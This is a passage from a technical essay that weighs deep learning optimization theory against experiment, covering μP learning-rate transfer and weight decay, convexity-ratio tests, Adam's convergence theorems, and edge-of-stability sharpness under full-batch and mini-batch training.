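| BERT-large, 350 million | 13 million | loss of 1.683 | 1.731 with an existing tuned setup |
| GPT-3, 6.7 billion | 40 million | loss of 1.98 | 2.03 with the original settings |

The GPT-3 comparison is the weakest of these. The team discovered afterward that its baseline used a different type of attention by mistake, and the two runs also used different numerical precision. Beating someone else's settings also doesn't prove that the copied ones were the best available. The learning-rate sweeps are better evidence, because the best rate could have moved under μP and didn't. Many researchers reused the same settings at every size, so that was a serious alternative to μP. When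 the team tried it under the standard scaling, training diverged for both the translation model and BERT-large.

The prediction has no fitted exponent, because μP's factors of n come from the theory. Without the theory, one could still make the best learning rate look constant afterward by measuring how it changes with n and dividing out the trend.

### How wide is wide enough?

For the method in *Tensor Programs V* to be useful, the small network must be wide enough that the best learning rate has stopped changing with width. But the loss must still be improving with width, or there would be no reason to train the large network. The limit theorem doesn't guarantee that any such width exists, and the paper leaves this puzzle unsolved.

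Ghosh, Wu and Bietti (2025), in *Understanding the Mechanisms of Fast Hyperparameter Transfer*, worked out when tuning the learning rate on a narrow network is better than tuning a larger one directly. Suppose the best loss at width n exceeds its infinite-width value by n^−α, and the best learning rate differs from its limit by n^−β. Near the optimum, the extra loss from a wrong learning rate grows with the square of the error, so using the narrow network's rate on a very wide one adds about n^−2β to the loss. For the same total compute, tuning on the narrow network is therefore better only if β is greater than α/2.

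For example, if α is 1, the loss at width 100 is 0.01 above its limit. If β is ½, copying the learning rate also adds 0.01 to the loss, and tuning on a small network has no advantage in the long run. If β is 1, copying adds only 0.0001. The general theory guarantees only the first case.

μP can also fail this test. In an artificial problem where the right answer depends on a few directions in random data, Ghosh and colleagues found that the best learning rate jumped abruptly at a width of 8,192. An engineer who tuned at smaller widths would have seen a stable value and chosen the wrong one for larger networks. Hayou has since proved that the best rate converges for networks with linear neurons, which *Learning Rate Transfer for Hybrid Transformer-SSM Architectures* (2026) describes as the first formal proof of transfer across width. However, as Ghosh and colleagues point out, convergence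 can still be too slow to be useful.

One proposed explanation for why the best learning rate transfers across widths is that most of the fall in loss comes from a few directions in each weight matrix. These directions behave almost identically at every width and largely determine the best learning rate. The remaining directions explain why wider networks reach a lower loss. Measurements on language models trained with Adam fit this account. With Muon, the fall in loss is spread over many more directions, so evidence of reliable transfer under Adam may not carry over.

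### Does μP work for the reason it gives?

μP aims to make each training step change a layer's output by the same relative amount at every width. To work out the right step size, it needs to know how strongly the weights and their updates align with the layer's inputs. At width n, a random set of weights has an alignment of only about 1/√n with a given input, while an update calculated from that input is fully aligned with it. The same percentage change in the weights therefore has 10 times as much effect as it would without this difference at width 100, and 100 times as much at width 10,000. μP compensates by making smaller relative updates in wider networks.

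Kosson, Welborn and colleagues (2025), in *Weight Decay may matter more than muP for Learning Rate Transfer*, measured these alignments while training LLaMA-style language models. The updates were more strongly aligned only briefly at the start, and the ratio between the two alignments soon fell to about 1 at every width. Wide networks then no longer needed smaller updates.

The learning rate still transferred well because of weight decay. After a while, weight decay shrinks the weights as fast as the updates grow them, and the relative size of an update then depends only on the learning rate multiplied by the weight decay. Engineers had already found that μP works best with "independent" weight decay, which keeps this product constant as the width changes. Under μP, a network 16 times as wide should have relative updates one quarter as large throughout training. With independent weight decay,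 they start at one quarter but gradually rise to match those of the narrow network. They do stay at one quarter with ordinary weight decay, but the learning rate then transfers poorly.

So the theory's step sizes were wrong for most of training, and a correction engineers had found by experiment made up for the error. *Tensor Programs V* had listed weight decay among the settings that don't transfer. The theory's success here seems to be due to one of the lucky cancellations that Meehl thought were rare.

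Kosson and colleagues attribute part of the failure to μP's limit, in which the width goes to infinity while the batch size stays fixed. Their batches contained about a million tokens, but their layers had at most 6,144 inputs. In their simplified model, all the other tokens then affect a given token's output about 13 times as much as that token's own gradient does, which destroys the alignment that μP assumes.

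They conclude that μP mainly acts as an extra warmup, keeping updates small at the start of training. To test this, they replaced its learning-rate scaling with a warmup that raises the rate exponentially. This could restore good transfer, though it sometimes needed tuning and was less stable at high learning rates. A longer linear warmup didn't restore good transfer.

Kalra and Barkeshli (2026), in *Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate*, reached a different conclusion by comparing μP with a standard setup that divides every learning rate by the width. The setups differ in four ways, so they trained language models with all 16 combinations, at widths from 128 to 2,048. Most of μP's advantage came from the learning rate of the word embeddings. The standard setup matched μP once they stopped reducing this rate, and training with μP became unstable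 when they reduced it.

This supports part of the original explanation. *Tensor Programs V* had warned that reducing every learning rate with width would leave the embeddings of a wide network almost untrained. But it didn't predict that slow embeddings would make training unstable, and the smaller initial weights in the output layer mattered very little.

The two sets of experiments conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Kosson and colleagues changed how the learning rate of the hidden layers scales with width, while Kalra and Barkeshli divided that rate by the width in every run. Kalra and Barkeshli also kept the product of learning rate and weight decay constant, the correction Kosson and colleagues consider essential. They did find good transfer in some setups without weight decay, but Kosson and colleagues explain that without decay, the weights keep growing until the relative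 size of the updates hardly depends on the learning rate.

μP's explanation is therefore only partly right. Matching the relative changes in layer outputs across widths does seem to make learning rates transfer, and the embeddings do need a rate that doesn't shrink with width. But the infinite-width calculation gives the right updates for the hidden layers only early in training.

It also assumes the number of training steps stays fixed as the width grows. Engineers often train on a fixed number of tokens per parameter instead, so a network 16 times as wide gets about 256 times as many steps at the same batch size. Kalra and Barkeshli found that errors in the copied learning rate hurt performance more in this setting when they used weight decay. Their evidence comes from one dataset and one run for each combination of settings.

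Other teams report mostly favorable results. The best learning rates for the video model in *Summer-22B* (2026) transferred from 30 million to 1 billion parameters, and *LpWM* (2026) reports transfer across width with occasional exceptions. But *Scaling laws for amplitude surrogates* (2026) reports clear instability when the learning rate was copied to large networks, possibly because of a modified attention mechanism. Engineers with an unusual architecture should therefore check the copied rate at an intermediate width before a large run.

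### A critic changes his mind

μP is a large part of why LawrenceC, the author of *The paper that killed deep learning theory*, became more positive about theory. In *Quick Paper Review*, he had written that learning mechanics had mostly explained facts that were already known. *Quick Paper Review* treats μP as the notable exception, but adds that engineers could have found its rules by experiment or with a simple toy model.

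A few days later he published *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory (three days ago)*. He had thought μP was one brilliant person's achievement, but he learned from further reading that it grew out of earlier work on how signals pass through randomly initialized networks. He now says this line of work has made cumulative progress and produced falsifiable predictions that experiments have confirmed. He still doubts that theory can explain why trained networks generalize or which features they learn, and he agrees with a commenter that μP has little relevance to safety.

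The history is a good reason to expect more from this line of research, but it isn't additional evidence that μP's explanation is correct. The post doesn't discuss the findings about weight decay. His earlier point about toy models still applies, because the two-layer example above is enough to show why the scale of the updates matters. The full theory adds a proof that, within its family of scalings, μP is the only stable choice that lets every layer learn as much as possible in very wide networks.

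### Choosing what goes to infinity

The kernel limit failed because it removes feature learning, which pretraining depends on. Researchers could have detected this without knowing the constant in the error, by measuring how far each weight moves at two different widths. In the two-layer example, that movement falls from 0.05 to 0.005 as the width rises from 100 to 10,000, which would have shown it shrinking toward zero. Aitchison (2019), in *Why bigger is not always better*, had already objected that infinite networks with a fixed kernel can't learn representations.

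μP keeps feature learning, but its limit makes the width much larger than both the batch size and the number of steps. Large language models are usually trained with the opposite proportions. A better limit might let all three grow together in the proportions that engineers use. A good first test would be whether it reproduces the fall in the alignment ratio to about 1, since that is where μP's own calculation goes wrong.

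## Does it matter that the assumptions are false on real training runs?

The convex bound for learning-rate schedules matched the loss curves of language models, even though their loss isn't convex. Perhaps the proof needs much less than convexity. Tran and colleagues tested this idea in the July 2024 version of their paper, which they later retitled *Reevaluating Theoretical Analysis Methods for Optimization in Deep Learning*. They measured the inequality that the proof takes from convexity, rather than convexity itself.

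### The convexity ratio

The standard proof for SGD uses convexity only to show that the total excess loss is no larger than the sum of ⟨∇f(xₜ), xₜ − z⟩ over a run, where z is a set of low-loss weights. The rest of the proof limits that sum for any loss with bounded gradients. Tran and colleagues therefore divide the sum by the total excess loss:

convexity ratio = Σ⟨∇f(xₜ), xₜ − z⟩ / Σ[f(xₜ) − f(z)]

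For a convex loss the ratio is at least 1. If it is a smaller positive number K, the proof still works, but the bound is 1/K times as large. A bound of 0.1 nats becomes 0.2 nats when K is 0.5 and 1 nat when K is 0.1. The bound still depends on T in the same way, provided K doesn't shrink as runs get longer. If the ratio is negative, no multiple of the sum limits the excess loss, so the argument gives no bound.

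This test is more informative than a search for non-convex spots. A theorist can respond to a non-convex spot by switching to a weaker assumption, but a negative ratio rules out every assumption that implies the same inequality with the same z.

Tran and colleagues used the final weights of an earlier training run as z. They also checked convexity over a single step by comparing the loss at the previous weights with the tangent at the current ones. They trained each network with AdamW and with SGD with momentum.

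| Task | Over a single step | Convexity ratio |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 (small images) | convex on average | above 0.5 |
| BERT (language model) | switches back and forth | between 0.1 and 1 |
| GPT-2 (language model) | convex on average | negative |
| ResNet-18 on ImageNet (larger images) | non-convex | similar failure |

The usual argument can explain the training on CIFAR-10 with a slightly looser bound, and the training of BERT with a bound up to ten times looser. It can't explain the other two runs. The argument worked for ResNet-18 on one dataset but not the other, so we can't settle the question for an architecture in general. The GPT-2 result is also odd, because the loss looked convex from each step to the next but not over the distance to the reference weights.

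### Smoothness and overshooting

Proofs for non-convex losses usually assume smoothness instead. Tran and colleagues estimated the smoothness constant L by dividing the change in the gradient over one step by the length of the step. The estimates stayed bounded but were often between 10³ and 10⁶. Plain gradient descent is guaranteed to lower the loss only if the learning rate is below 2/L, which for these values is between 0.000002 and 0.002.

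The estimates also rose whenever the schedule lowered the learning rate. This is a problem for any rule that picks a learning rate by minimizing a bound with a fixed L, because L then depends on the learning rate.

*Understanding Practical Optimization in Machine Learning* (Shulgin, 2026) assumes, more realistically, that each layer has its own smoothness, which can vary during training. Measurements from a small GPT model differed substantially between layers, and this assumption matched them better than a single constant did. Laymon's test requires this kind of improvement, though we would expect a model with more fitted constants to match the data better anyway.

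Tran and colleagues also measured the inner product of each step with the gradient after it, and the result seems more damaging at first. A negative value means the loss is still falling in the direction of the step, and a positive value means the step went past the lowest point in that direction. The average was positive in every deep learning experiment except GPT-2 trained on a text collection called the Pile, and it turned positive for GPT-2 too when they shuffled the data or used a different dataset. They know of no standard smoothness-based analysis that predicts this, and conclude that such analyses are problematic in practice.

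But a positive value is compatible with the basic argument. Suppose the loss is x²/2, so that L is 1, and take one step from x = 1 with a learning rate of 1.9. The new weight is −0.9, and the inner product is (−0.9) × (−1.9) = 1.71. The loss has still fallen, from 0.5 to 0.405, as the theory guarantees for learning rates below 2. For any convex loss, this inner product is at least as large as the change in the loss, so a positive value is unsurprising when the loss falls only slightly per step. The measurement counts against proofs that require shorter steps, and it fits the picture of weights bouncing between the walls of a valley.

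Tran and colleagues also tried changing the optimizer to suit the theory. They multiplied each step by a random number from an exponential distribution with mean 1, which makes the expected change in loss equal to the expected inner product between the new gradient and the unscaled step. This equality doesn't require convexity or smoothness. In GPT-2 training, the summed loss changes and the summed inner products stayed close. Since the equality is a theorem, the agreement mostly shows that the measurements were accurate, but it also gives theorists a quantity they can trust in a real network.

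### Why does convex theory fit a network that fails the test?

Convexity-based reasoning fails on GPT-2, but a convexity-based bound matches the loss curves of similar models. The forecasts by Bu and colleagues also worked for ResNet-18 on ImageNet, although its loss looked non-convex even over a single step.

A weaker form of convexity is the obvious explanation, since the last-iterate proof requires the convexity inequality only among the visited points and a minimum. Bu and colleagues also cite measurements in which the most negative curvatures shrink soon after training starts, leaving the loss close to convex around the current weights. However, a negative ratio violates even this weaker condition if z is that minimum.

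The ratio also depends on the choice of z, and a network has many equally good sets of weights to choose from. Swapping two hidden neurons, for example, changes the weights without changing the output. Consider the two-weight loss (uv − 1)². At u = v = 0.5, the loss is 0.5625 and the gradient is −0.75 in both directions, so gradient descent will move toward the minimum at u = v = 1. The ratio is 0.75/0.5625, or about 1.3, when measured against that minimum, but −2.25/0.5625 = −4 when measured against the equally good minimum at u = v = −1. A theorist who used the second minimum would wrongly reject convex theory, even though it could explain this run if z were the first.

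For plain SGD with a fixed learning rate, the update rule gives a simple meaning to the sign. On average,

2γ Σ⟨∇f(xₜ), xₜ − z⟩ = (starting distance to z)² − (final distance to z)² + γ² Σ‖gₜ‖²

The last term can't be negative, so a negative ratio means training ended farther from z than it began. This can easily happen when z comes from another run. If two runs leave the same starting point in perpendicular directions and each travels a distance of 100, each one's distance from the other's endpoint grows from 100 to 141. GPT-2's negative ratio may therefore reflect the distance between two solutions more than the path to either. The formula doesn't apply directly to AdamW, though, and the same procedure gave good ratios on CIFAR-10.

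Measuring against a run's own final weights has the opposite problem, because with full-batch gradient descent the final distance is then zero and the sum is positive whatever the shape of the loss. *No Wrong Turns* (2023) compared sampled gradients with the direction to the final weights of the same run and found stable, predictable patterns throughout training. A positive sum is weak evidence in such a comparison, because it could hardly have been negative. The steadiness from step to step and the size of the sum relative to the excess loss are more informative.

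Recent measurements also suggest that the loss looks convex over short distances but not always over long ones. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) compared pairs of possible mini-batch updates from the same weights and found that the loss always looked convex between them. It also cites earlier experiments in which the loss rose sharply along the straight line from early weights to final ones. The last-iterate proof involves intermediate distances, since it compares each visited point with points visited many steps earlier.

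Another explanation is that the successful predictions never depended on convexity. The sudden drop in loss during the cooldown follows from any theory in which slow progress depends on the sum of the learning rates and a disturbance depends on the most recent ones. The river-valley picture and the convex bound both have these two components. Bu and colleagues' forecasts are especially weak evidence for convexity, because the fitted values of D and G could compensate for errors in the assumptions.

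Luck is a less likely explanation, because Schaipp and colleagues got the drop and the factor of two between base learning rates without fitting D or G, and Bu and colleagues found similar curves for several architectures and optimizers. The theorists could choose which bound to use, which makes the agreement less impressive but doesn't explain why it held across these networks.

The choice of z probably explains much of the failed test, and the successful test is little evidence for convexity because rival theories make the same prediction. An experiment could separate these explanations by checking the inequality between many pairs of points on a single GPT-2 run whose loss curve the bound matches. If the inequality holds for most pairs, the proof may describe the run. If it fails for most pairs and the curve still matches, the match must come from something the convex bound shares with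 the rival theories.

### Can Adam fail to converge?

Adam was already in wide use when theorists proved that it can fail. Adam keeps two running averages, one of the gradient and one of its square, and divides the first by the square root of the second. The settings β₁ and β₂ control how slowly past gradients fade from the two averages. Common choices are 0.9 and 0.999, or 0.9 and 0.95 for large language models.

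In 2018, Sashank Reddi and colleagues proved that for any settings with β₁ < √β₂, there is a problem on which Adam goes to the wrong answer. Both common choices satisfy this condition. *On the Principles Behind Neural Network Optimizers* (Zhang, 2026) restates their example. A single weight θ lies between −1 and 1, and the data form n mini-batches. The loss is nθ on one mini-batch and −θ on each of the others. The slopes add up to n − (n − 1) = 1, so the average loss is lowest at θ = −1.

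Adam can nevertheless end at θ = 1. The rare large gradient points in the right direction, but it also increases the average of squared gradients, so Adam divides it by a large number. If that average then decays quickly, Adam takes nearly full-sized steps in the wrong direction until the next large gradient. The table shows the net movement of θ per pass through the data once the averages have settled, in units of the learning rate, with β₁ = 0 and θ away from its limits. Negative numbers mean movement toward the minimum.

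| β₂ | 20 mini-batches | 100 mini-batches |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | +1.8 | +43 |
| 0.999 | −0.20 | +0.15 |
| 0.9999 | −0.22 | −0.07 |

Reddi and colleagues fix β₂ first and then choose the problem. With β₂ = 0.999, Adam succeeds on 20 mini-batches, but the researchers can make it fail by choosing a problem with 100. If the user raises β₂ to 0.9999, the researchers can choose one with 1,000. An engineer starts with a fixed dataset and batch size and then chooses β₂, and 0.9999 is large enough for 100 mini-batches.

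Zhang and colleagues proved in 2022 that this works much more generally. For a fixed class of smooth problems, Adam with a large enough β₂ and shrinking steps approaches a region where the gradient is small, and under a stronger condition on the noise the gradient goes to zero. The two theorems don't conflict, because the other theorem chooses a problem on which Adam fails after β₂ is set, whereas Zhang and colleagues choose β₂ to suit the class of problems.

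The 2018 theorem correctly shows that there is a problem on which Adam fails to converge, but concluding that a real run may diverge also requires assuming that real datasets resemble that problem. A user who expected the default settings to be dangerous on the basis of the theorem would have been wrong. Researchers designed new optimizers to remove the danger, including AMSGrad, which never lets the average of squared gradients decrease, but plain Adam stayed more popular and was used to train the Llama and DeepSeek models.

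The 2022 result led to the more useful advice to raise β₂ when batches are small, because smaller batches divide the same dataset into more mini-batches. Zhang found this pattern in a sweep on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, and cites several reports that following the advice improved language-model training. He also proved that Adam can diverge to infinity when β₂ is too small, so the need for a large β₂ isn't just a weakness of the convergence proof.

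However, the theorem doesn't cover the settings people use. It requires 1 − β₂ to be at most of order 1/n⁵, where n is the number of mini-batches. For 10,000 mini-batches, that is 10⁻²⁰ if the hidden constant is 1, compared with 0.05 in a typical language-model run. In the small example above, 1 − β₂ only has to be about 4/n². Experiments give some support to the direction of the advice, but the theorem's threshold is far too strict to use.

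Neither theorem explains why Adam is better than SGD on language models. Milligan (2026) notes that classical theory predicts Adam to be no better than gradient descent, and traces part of its advantage to the many rare words in text, which slow gradient descent down but not Adam. According to Zhang, Adam even loses to gradient descent on simple random quadratics. Momentum also often speeds up training in practice, but Kim and Yun show in *Understanding Polyak's Momentum in Deep Learning May Require Rethinking Non-Convex Optimization* that under standard smooth non-convex theory, the best possible guarantee for a method with momentum can be worse than the known guarantee without it. As with simplex and the ellipsoid method, worst-case guarantees are a poor guide to which method works better in practice.

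### Do only the predictions matter?

In *The Methodology of Positive Economics* (1953), the economist Milton Friedman argued that a theory should be judged by its predictions, and that it is a mistake to ask separately whether its assumptions are realistic. For example, a theory that assumes an expert billiards player solves the equations of motion can predict his shots well, even if he has never seen the equations. On this view, a negative convexity ratio doesn't count against convex theory, because language models train as if their loss were convex and the schedule experiments are sufficient evidence.

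Friedman thought that theories have limits and should include a statement of what they are. The formula for falling bodies in a vacuum, for example, is accurate for a heavy ball dropped from a roof and useless for a feather. But he thought we could find these limits only by testing further predictions.

The philosopher Daniel Hausman replied in *Why Look Under the Hood?* (1992) with the example of buying a used car. A test drive would be enough if it covered every trip the buyer would ever make. It doesn't, so a sensible buyer also inspects the engine. A worn part is a reason to expect trouble on roads the test drive didn't include. Likewise, a theory's assumptions matter when someone wants to use it outside the conditions in which it has been tested.

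Friedman's position is reasonable for an engineer choosing a cooldown for a model much like those already tested, because the bound has worked on those models and understanding convexity better would hardly change the decision. Hausman's reply applies to an engineer who is about to train 100 times longer, or with an optimizer that nobody has compared with the bound. Testing the prediction directly would take as much compute as the planned run, whereas measuring gradients and distances on a smaller run takes little.

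Such an inspection can help in choosing Adam's β₂. Years of successful training with β₂ = 0.95 at batches of a million tokens are good evidence for using that value again at that batch size, but much weaker evidence for using it with a batch of a single short text. The track record alone gives no reason to expect a difference, but someone who knows how the influence of large gradients decays in Adam's running average would raise β₂ before training with the smaller batch.

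## Does theory built on full-batch gradients hold for mini-batch training?

Full-batch training is easier to analyze than ordinary training because it has no mini-batch noise. Two runs from the same starting weights follow the same path, so theorists can compare an equation's predictions with that path directly. But engineers almost always train with mini-batches, and a theory that is accurate for full-batch training may not hold there.

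### The stability threshold

Take the loss ½Sx² for a single weight x, where S is the curvature. Its gradient is Sx, so a gradient descent step with learning rate η gives

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ − ηSxₜ = (1 − ηS)xₜ

The error shrinks only if the multiplier 1 − ηS lies between −1 and 1. For positive curvature S, this means S must be below 2/η, which is 200 when η = 0.01.

| Curvature | Multiplier per step | Size of the error after 50 steps (was 1) |
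|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 0 |
| 190 | −0.9 | 0.005 |
| 200 | −1 | 1 |
| 210 | −1.1 | 117 |

At a curvature of 210, each step moves the weight across the minimum and leaves it 10% farther away than before. The loss grows with the square of that distance, so after 50 steps it is nearly 14,000 times as large.

With many weights, the curvature depends on the direction. The Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, gives the curvature in every direction, and on a quadratic loss the calculation above applies separately along each of its eigenvectors. The Hessian's largest eigenvalue, called the sharpness, is the largest curvature in any direction. If the sharpness of a quadratic loss exceeds 2/η, gradient descent diverges.

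### Training at the edge of stability

Standard proofs for gradient descent assume that the sharpness stays below 2/η along the whole path. In 2021, Jeremy Cohen, Simran Kaur and colleagues measured it during full-batch training of neural networks and found that it usually doesn't. The sharpness rose until it reached 2/η and then hovered there. The loss went up and down from step to step but kept falling over longer periods. They called this regime the edge of stability.

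Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024) describe a typical run in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, where they trained an image classifier with η = 0.01. The sharpness reached 200 at around step 2,900. The weights began to swing back and forth along the sharpest direction, and the growing swings pushed the loss up, as the quadratic calculation predicts. But instead of diverging, the network moved to a region where the sharpness was below 200, and the swings died down. The sharpness rose again and the cycle repeated. By about step 3,600, a second eigenvalue had also reached 200.

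In these results, the learning rate helps determine the curvature. With η = 0.005, the sharpness could have risen to 400. This contradicts the usual assumption behind such proofs, that curvature is a fixed property of the problem and the engineer has to find a learning rate small enough for it. The learning rate's effect on curvature may also explain why Tran and colleagues found that their estimates of the smoothness constant rose whenever the schedule lowered the learning rate.

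### Why the sharpness corrects itself

Alex Damian and colleagues explained the recovery in 2023 by adding one more term to the approximation of the loss. Suppose the weights are at a distance x from the center of the swings w̄, along the sharpest direction u. The gradient there is approximately

∇L(w̄ + xu) ≈ ∇L(w̄) + xSu + ½x²∇S

where S is now the sharpness and ∇S is the direction in which it rises fastest. A quadratic analysis stops after the second term, which changes sign whenever x does and keeps the weights swinging. The third term contains x², so its sign stays the same on both sides of the valley. It moves the weights by −½ηx²∇S on every step, toward lower sharpness, and this push grows with the swings.

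*The Multiple Timescales of Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability* (Berthier, 2026) includes an example with two weights, x and y. With its constant set to 1, the loss is ½yx² − y, so y is the curvature in the x direction. Each step changes y by η(1 − x²/2). With η = 0.01, the curvature rises by about 0.01 per step while x is close to zero, but falls by 0.49 per step when x is 10. The two effects balance when x² is 2.

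The expansion explains why the sharpness stops rising at 2/η, but it is still an open question why the sharpness rises in real networks.

### Central flows

The exact swings are hard to predict, especially when several directions are unstable at once. Cohen and Damian's team therefore averaged them out. Their central flow is a differential equation for the smoothed path of the weights. With one unstable direction, it is

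dw/dt = −η[∇L(w) + ½σ²∇S(w)]

where σ² is the average squared size of the swings. To find σ², they require the sharpness to stay at exactly 2/η, which gives

σ² = 2⟨∇S, −∇L⟩ / ‖∇S‖²

In the two-weight example, this is 2, the same balance point as before. With several unstable directions, σ² becomes a matrix, and similar conditions determine it uniquely. When the sharpness is below the threshold, σ² is zero and the equation reduces to gradient flow, the path that gradient descent would follow with infinitely small steps.

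The derivation is informal, but it has no constants that need to be fitted to the training run. The theorists took the plateau at 2/η from earlier experiments, so it doesn't count as a prediction. The path of the weights and the size of the swings do count as predictions, because the experiments could have contradicted both.

Cohen and colleagues tested six architectures, training a convolutional network, a ResNet and a Vision Transformer on part of CIFAR-10, and an LSTM, a Transformer and a Mamba model on a synthetic sorting task. In each case they ran gradient descent and the central flow from the same initial weights, with gradient flow for comparison. The central flow generally stayed close to gradient descent, while gradient flow moved much farther from it. The central flow also matched the smoothed loss curve and the network's outputs. In the Vision Transformer run, it correctly predicted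 the size of the swings in three unstable directions at the same time. They report the fit mainly in plots, so readers have to judge it partly by eye.

They are also explicit about where the approximation gets worse:

- It becomes less accurate as the learning rate grows. At very high rates, real training sometimes diverges, which never happens in the central flow.
- It often breaks down for networks with ReLU neurons, whose response has a sharp corner.
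- Large spikes in the gradient can throw it off course.
- It is usually less accurate for cross-entropy, the loss used in language modeling, than for mean squared error.

The equation also applies only to full-batch training without momentum. Solving it requires third derivatives of the loss, which take so much computation that the tests were limited to small networks. Engineers therefore can't use it to forecast a large run, and it is mainly useful as an explanation.

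### Accurate numbers or a proof?

Gradient flow can approximate gradient descent much more accurately than proofs guarantee. Theorists have proved bounds on how far the two can drift apart, but these bounds grow exponentially over time, at a rate set by the most negative curvature. If that curvature is −1 and the learning rate η is 0.01, the bound grows by a factor of about e³⁰, or 10¹³, over 3,000 steps. In practice, the two paths stay close until the sharpness reaches 2/η. Someone who relied on the bound would therefore expect gradient flow to be useless early in training, when it works well.

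The central flow's accurate predictions are better evidence that it describes a given network than a proof with loose bounds would be. It predicts thousands of training steps in a very high-dimensional space, where small errors could easily accumulate, so a theory based on the wrong mechanism would probably fail.

Damian's 2023 paper proved that, under certain conditions, gradient descent stays close to a path on which the sharpness never exceeds 2/η. One condition is that only one eigenvalue reaches this threshold, but in real networks several often do.

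But a proof can identify the conditions under which a result holds. Without one, the researchers found the trouble with ReLU and cross-entropy by experiment, and there may be other exceptions they haven't tested. Berthier has made some progress toward a proof by treating the loss as a river valley with very steep sides. As the slope of the river becomes infinitely small compared with that of the sides, gradient descent approaches the central flow. This is a better limit than letting the learning rate go to zero, which removes the edge of stability. Berthier describes the results as strongly supported conjectures rather than theorems. They assume that the limiting path stays in the stable region, and the central flow fails in some artificial examples where the path leaves it.

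Accurate predictions are also not enough to settle on one theory. *Edge Flow* (2026) proposes a different equation that, like the central flow, matches gradient descent on a convolutional network. The newer equation also reproduces how the sharpness first overshoots 2/η, which the central flow leaves out by design. *Rod Flow* (2026) proposes another equation, which follows gradient descent more closely than the central flow does on a loss with two weights. Theorists have begun to look for a common framework, as in *Unifying Central Flow, Rod Flow, and the Edge Coupling* (2026). The evidence is therefore stronger for the push toward lower sharpness, which these models share, than for any one equation.

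### From sharpness to batch sharpness

The full-batch prediction that sharpness settles at 2/η doesn't hold for mini-batch training, where it settles lower. In *SGD at the Edge of Stability*, Liao, Kolomvaki and Kyrillidis (2026) trained small image classifiers at η = 0.01, where 2/η is 200. In a fully connected network, the sharpness settled at about 208 with full batches and 191 with batches of 50 images. In a convolutional network, it settled at about 202 with full batches and 131 with batches of 50.

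The 2021 paper had already reported that the sharpness doesn't level off at any fixed value under SGD. Its authors suggested that the idea might still generalize, but with some quantity other than the full-batch sharpness. Andreyev and Beneventano (2024), in *Edge of Stochastic Stability*, proposed such a quantity. Each mini-batch B has its own loss, with its own gradient g and Hessian H, and they define

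batch sharpness = E[gᵀHg] / E[‖g‖²]

where E is the average over random batches. This is the curvature of each batch's loss in the direction of the step that SGD would take on it, with more weight on batches with large gradients.

A small example shows why batch sharpness can matter more than ordinary sharpness. Suppose there are two weights, u and v, and two mini-batches, with losses 105u² and 105v². The average loss has a curvature of 105 in every direction, so full-batch training with η = 0.01 converges almost at once. But each SGD step multiplies one of the two weights by −1.1 and leaves the other unchanged, so SGD diverges. The batch sharpness is 210, which correctly puts this problem above the threshold of 200.

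Andreyev and Beneventano measured batch sharpness in a fully connected network, a convolutional network and a ResNet, mostly on 8,000 images from CIFAR-10. Batch sharpness rose to about 2/η and stayed there at every batch size they tried, while ordinary sharpness leveled off at a lower value, especially with small batches.

### Progress or rescue?

Andreyev and Beneventano introduced the new quantity after the old one had failed, so its plateau could be a coincidence that they found by searching. They also show that a different ratio, which combines mini-batch gradients with the full-batch Hessian, is close to 2/η whenever SGD oscillates. This happens even on a quadratic loss where training is stable and the weights jitter around the minimum. A plateau at 2/η is therefore weak evidence by itself.

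Their experiments with mid-run changes are more convincing because they test the theory more severely than the plateau alone does. When they raised the learning rate or reduced the batch size, the loss spiked, and batch sharpness then settled near the new value of 2/η. Ordinary sharpness had been below both the old and the new threshold, so a theory based on it would have predicted no disturbance. The spikes appeared only if the change came after batch sharpness had reached 2/η, although the other ratio had been near that value for most of training.

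They also proved that if batch sharpness is slightly above 2/η, the average squared mini-batch gradient grows exponentially on a quadratic approximation of the loss. The theorem gives a reason, independent of the experiments, to care about the threshold. It doesn't explain why batch sharpness rises to the threshold, and it remains puzzling that batch sharpness fell before it began to rise when they lowered the learning rate.

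By Lakatos's standard this counts as progress, since the new quantity correctly predicted when a change would disturb training. But the definition has since changed. Liao's team, and Andreyev's group in a later paper, compute the curvature ratio for each batch and then average the ratios. Suppose one batch has a curvature of 100 and a squared gradient norm of 9, and another has a curvature of 300 and a squared gradient norm of 1. The original definition gives 120 and the newer one gives 200. The two values could be close in real networks, but anyone predicting that training settles at exactly 2/η should specify which definition they are using.

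### Testing the size of the gap

Liao and colleagues extended Damian's explanation to predict how far below the full-batch value the sharpness should settle. Each step multiplies the swing by about −(1 + ηy), where y is the amount by which the sharpness exceeds 2/η, and mini-batch noise then adds a random disturbance. If y were zero, these disturbances would accumulate and the swings would keep growing. The sharpness therefore has to settle where y is negative, so that each step shrinks the swing a little. Balancing the two effects gives

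gap = ηcv/(4a)

Here v is the variance of the gradient noise in the sharpest direction, a is how strongly training pushes the sharpness up, and c is how strongly the swings push it down. Since v is roughly inversely proportional to batch size, the gap should be too.

In the fully connected network, the formula correctly predicts that the gap shrinks as batches grow, and it is roughly right about how fast. The gap was 17 for batches of 50, so the formula predicts 0.85 for batches of 1,000. The measured gap was about 0.4. Across all batch sizes, the fitted exponent was −1.27, while the formula predicts −1. Part of the difference may come from the small dataset. A batch of 1,000 is a fifth of its 5,000 images, and random samples that large vary less than the formula assumes.

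The formula's other predictions did worse. Quadrupling the learning rate from 0.005 to 0.02 would quadruple the gap if nothing else changed, but the measured gap fell from 4.27 to 2.29. Liao's team suggests that a and c also depend on the learning rate, a plausible explanation, but one made after the fact. The formula's prediction of the gap's absolute size remains untested, because a is hard to measure and often came out negative. With cross-entropy loss, the convolutional network never reached the edge of stability; its sharpness peaked at about 95 and then fell to about 15.

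Liao's power law linking the gap to batch size conflicts with the earlier experiments. Andreyev and Beneventano found no such law, but they measured the gap from 2/η instead of from the full-batch result. For the fully connected network above, measuring from 2/η would make the gap negative for batches of 1,000, since the sharpness of 207 is above the 2/η value of 200. So the power law depends on the choice of baseline, though Liao's choice is reasonable because full-batch training also settles slightly above 2/η.

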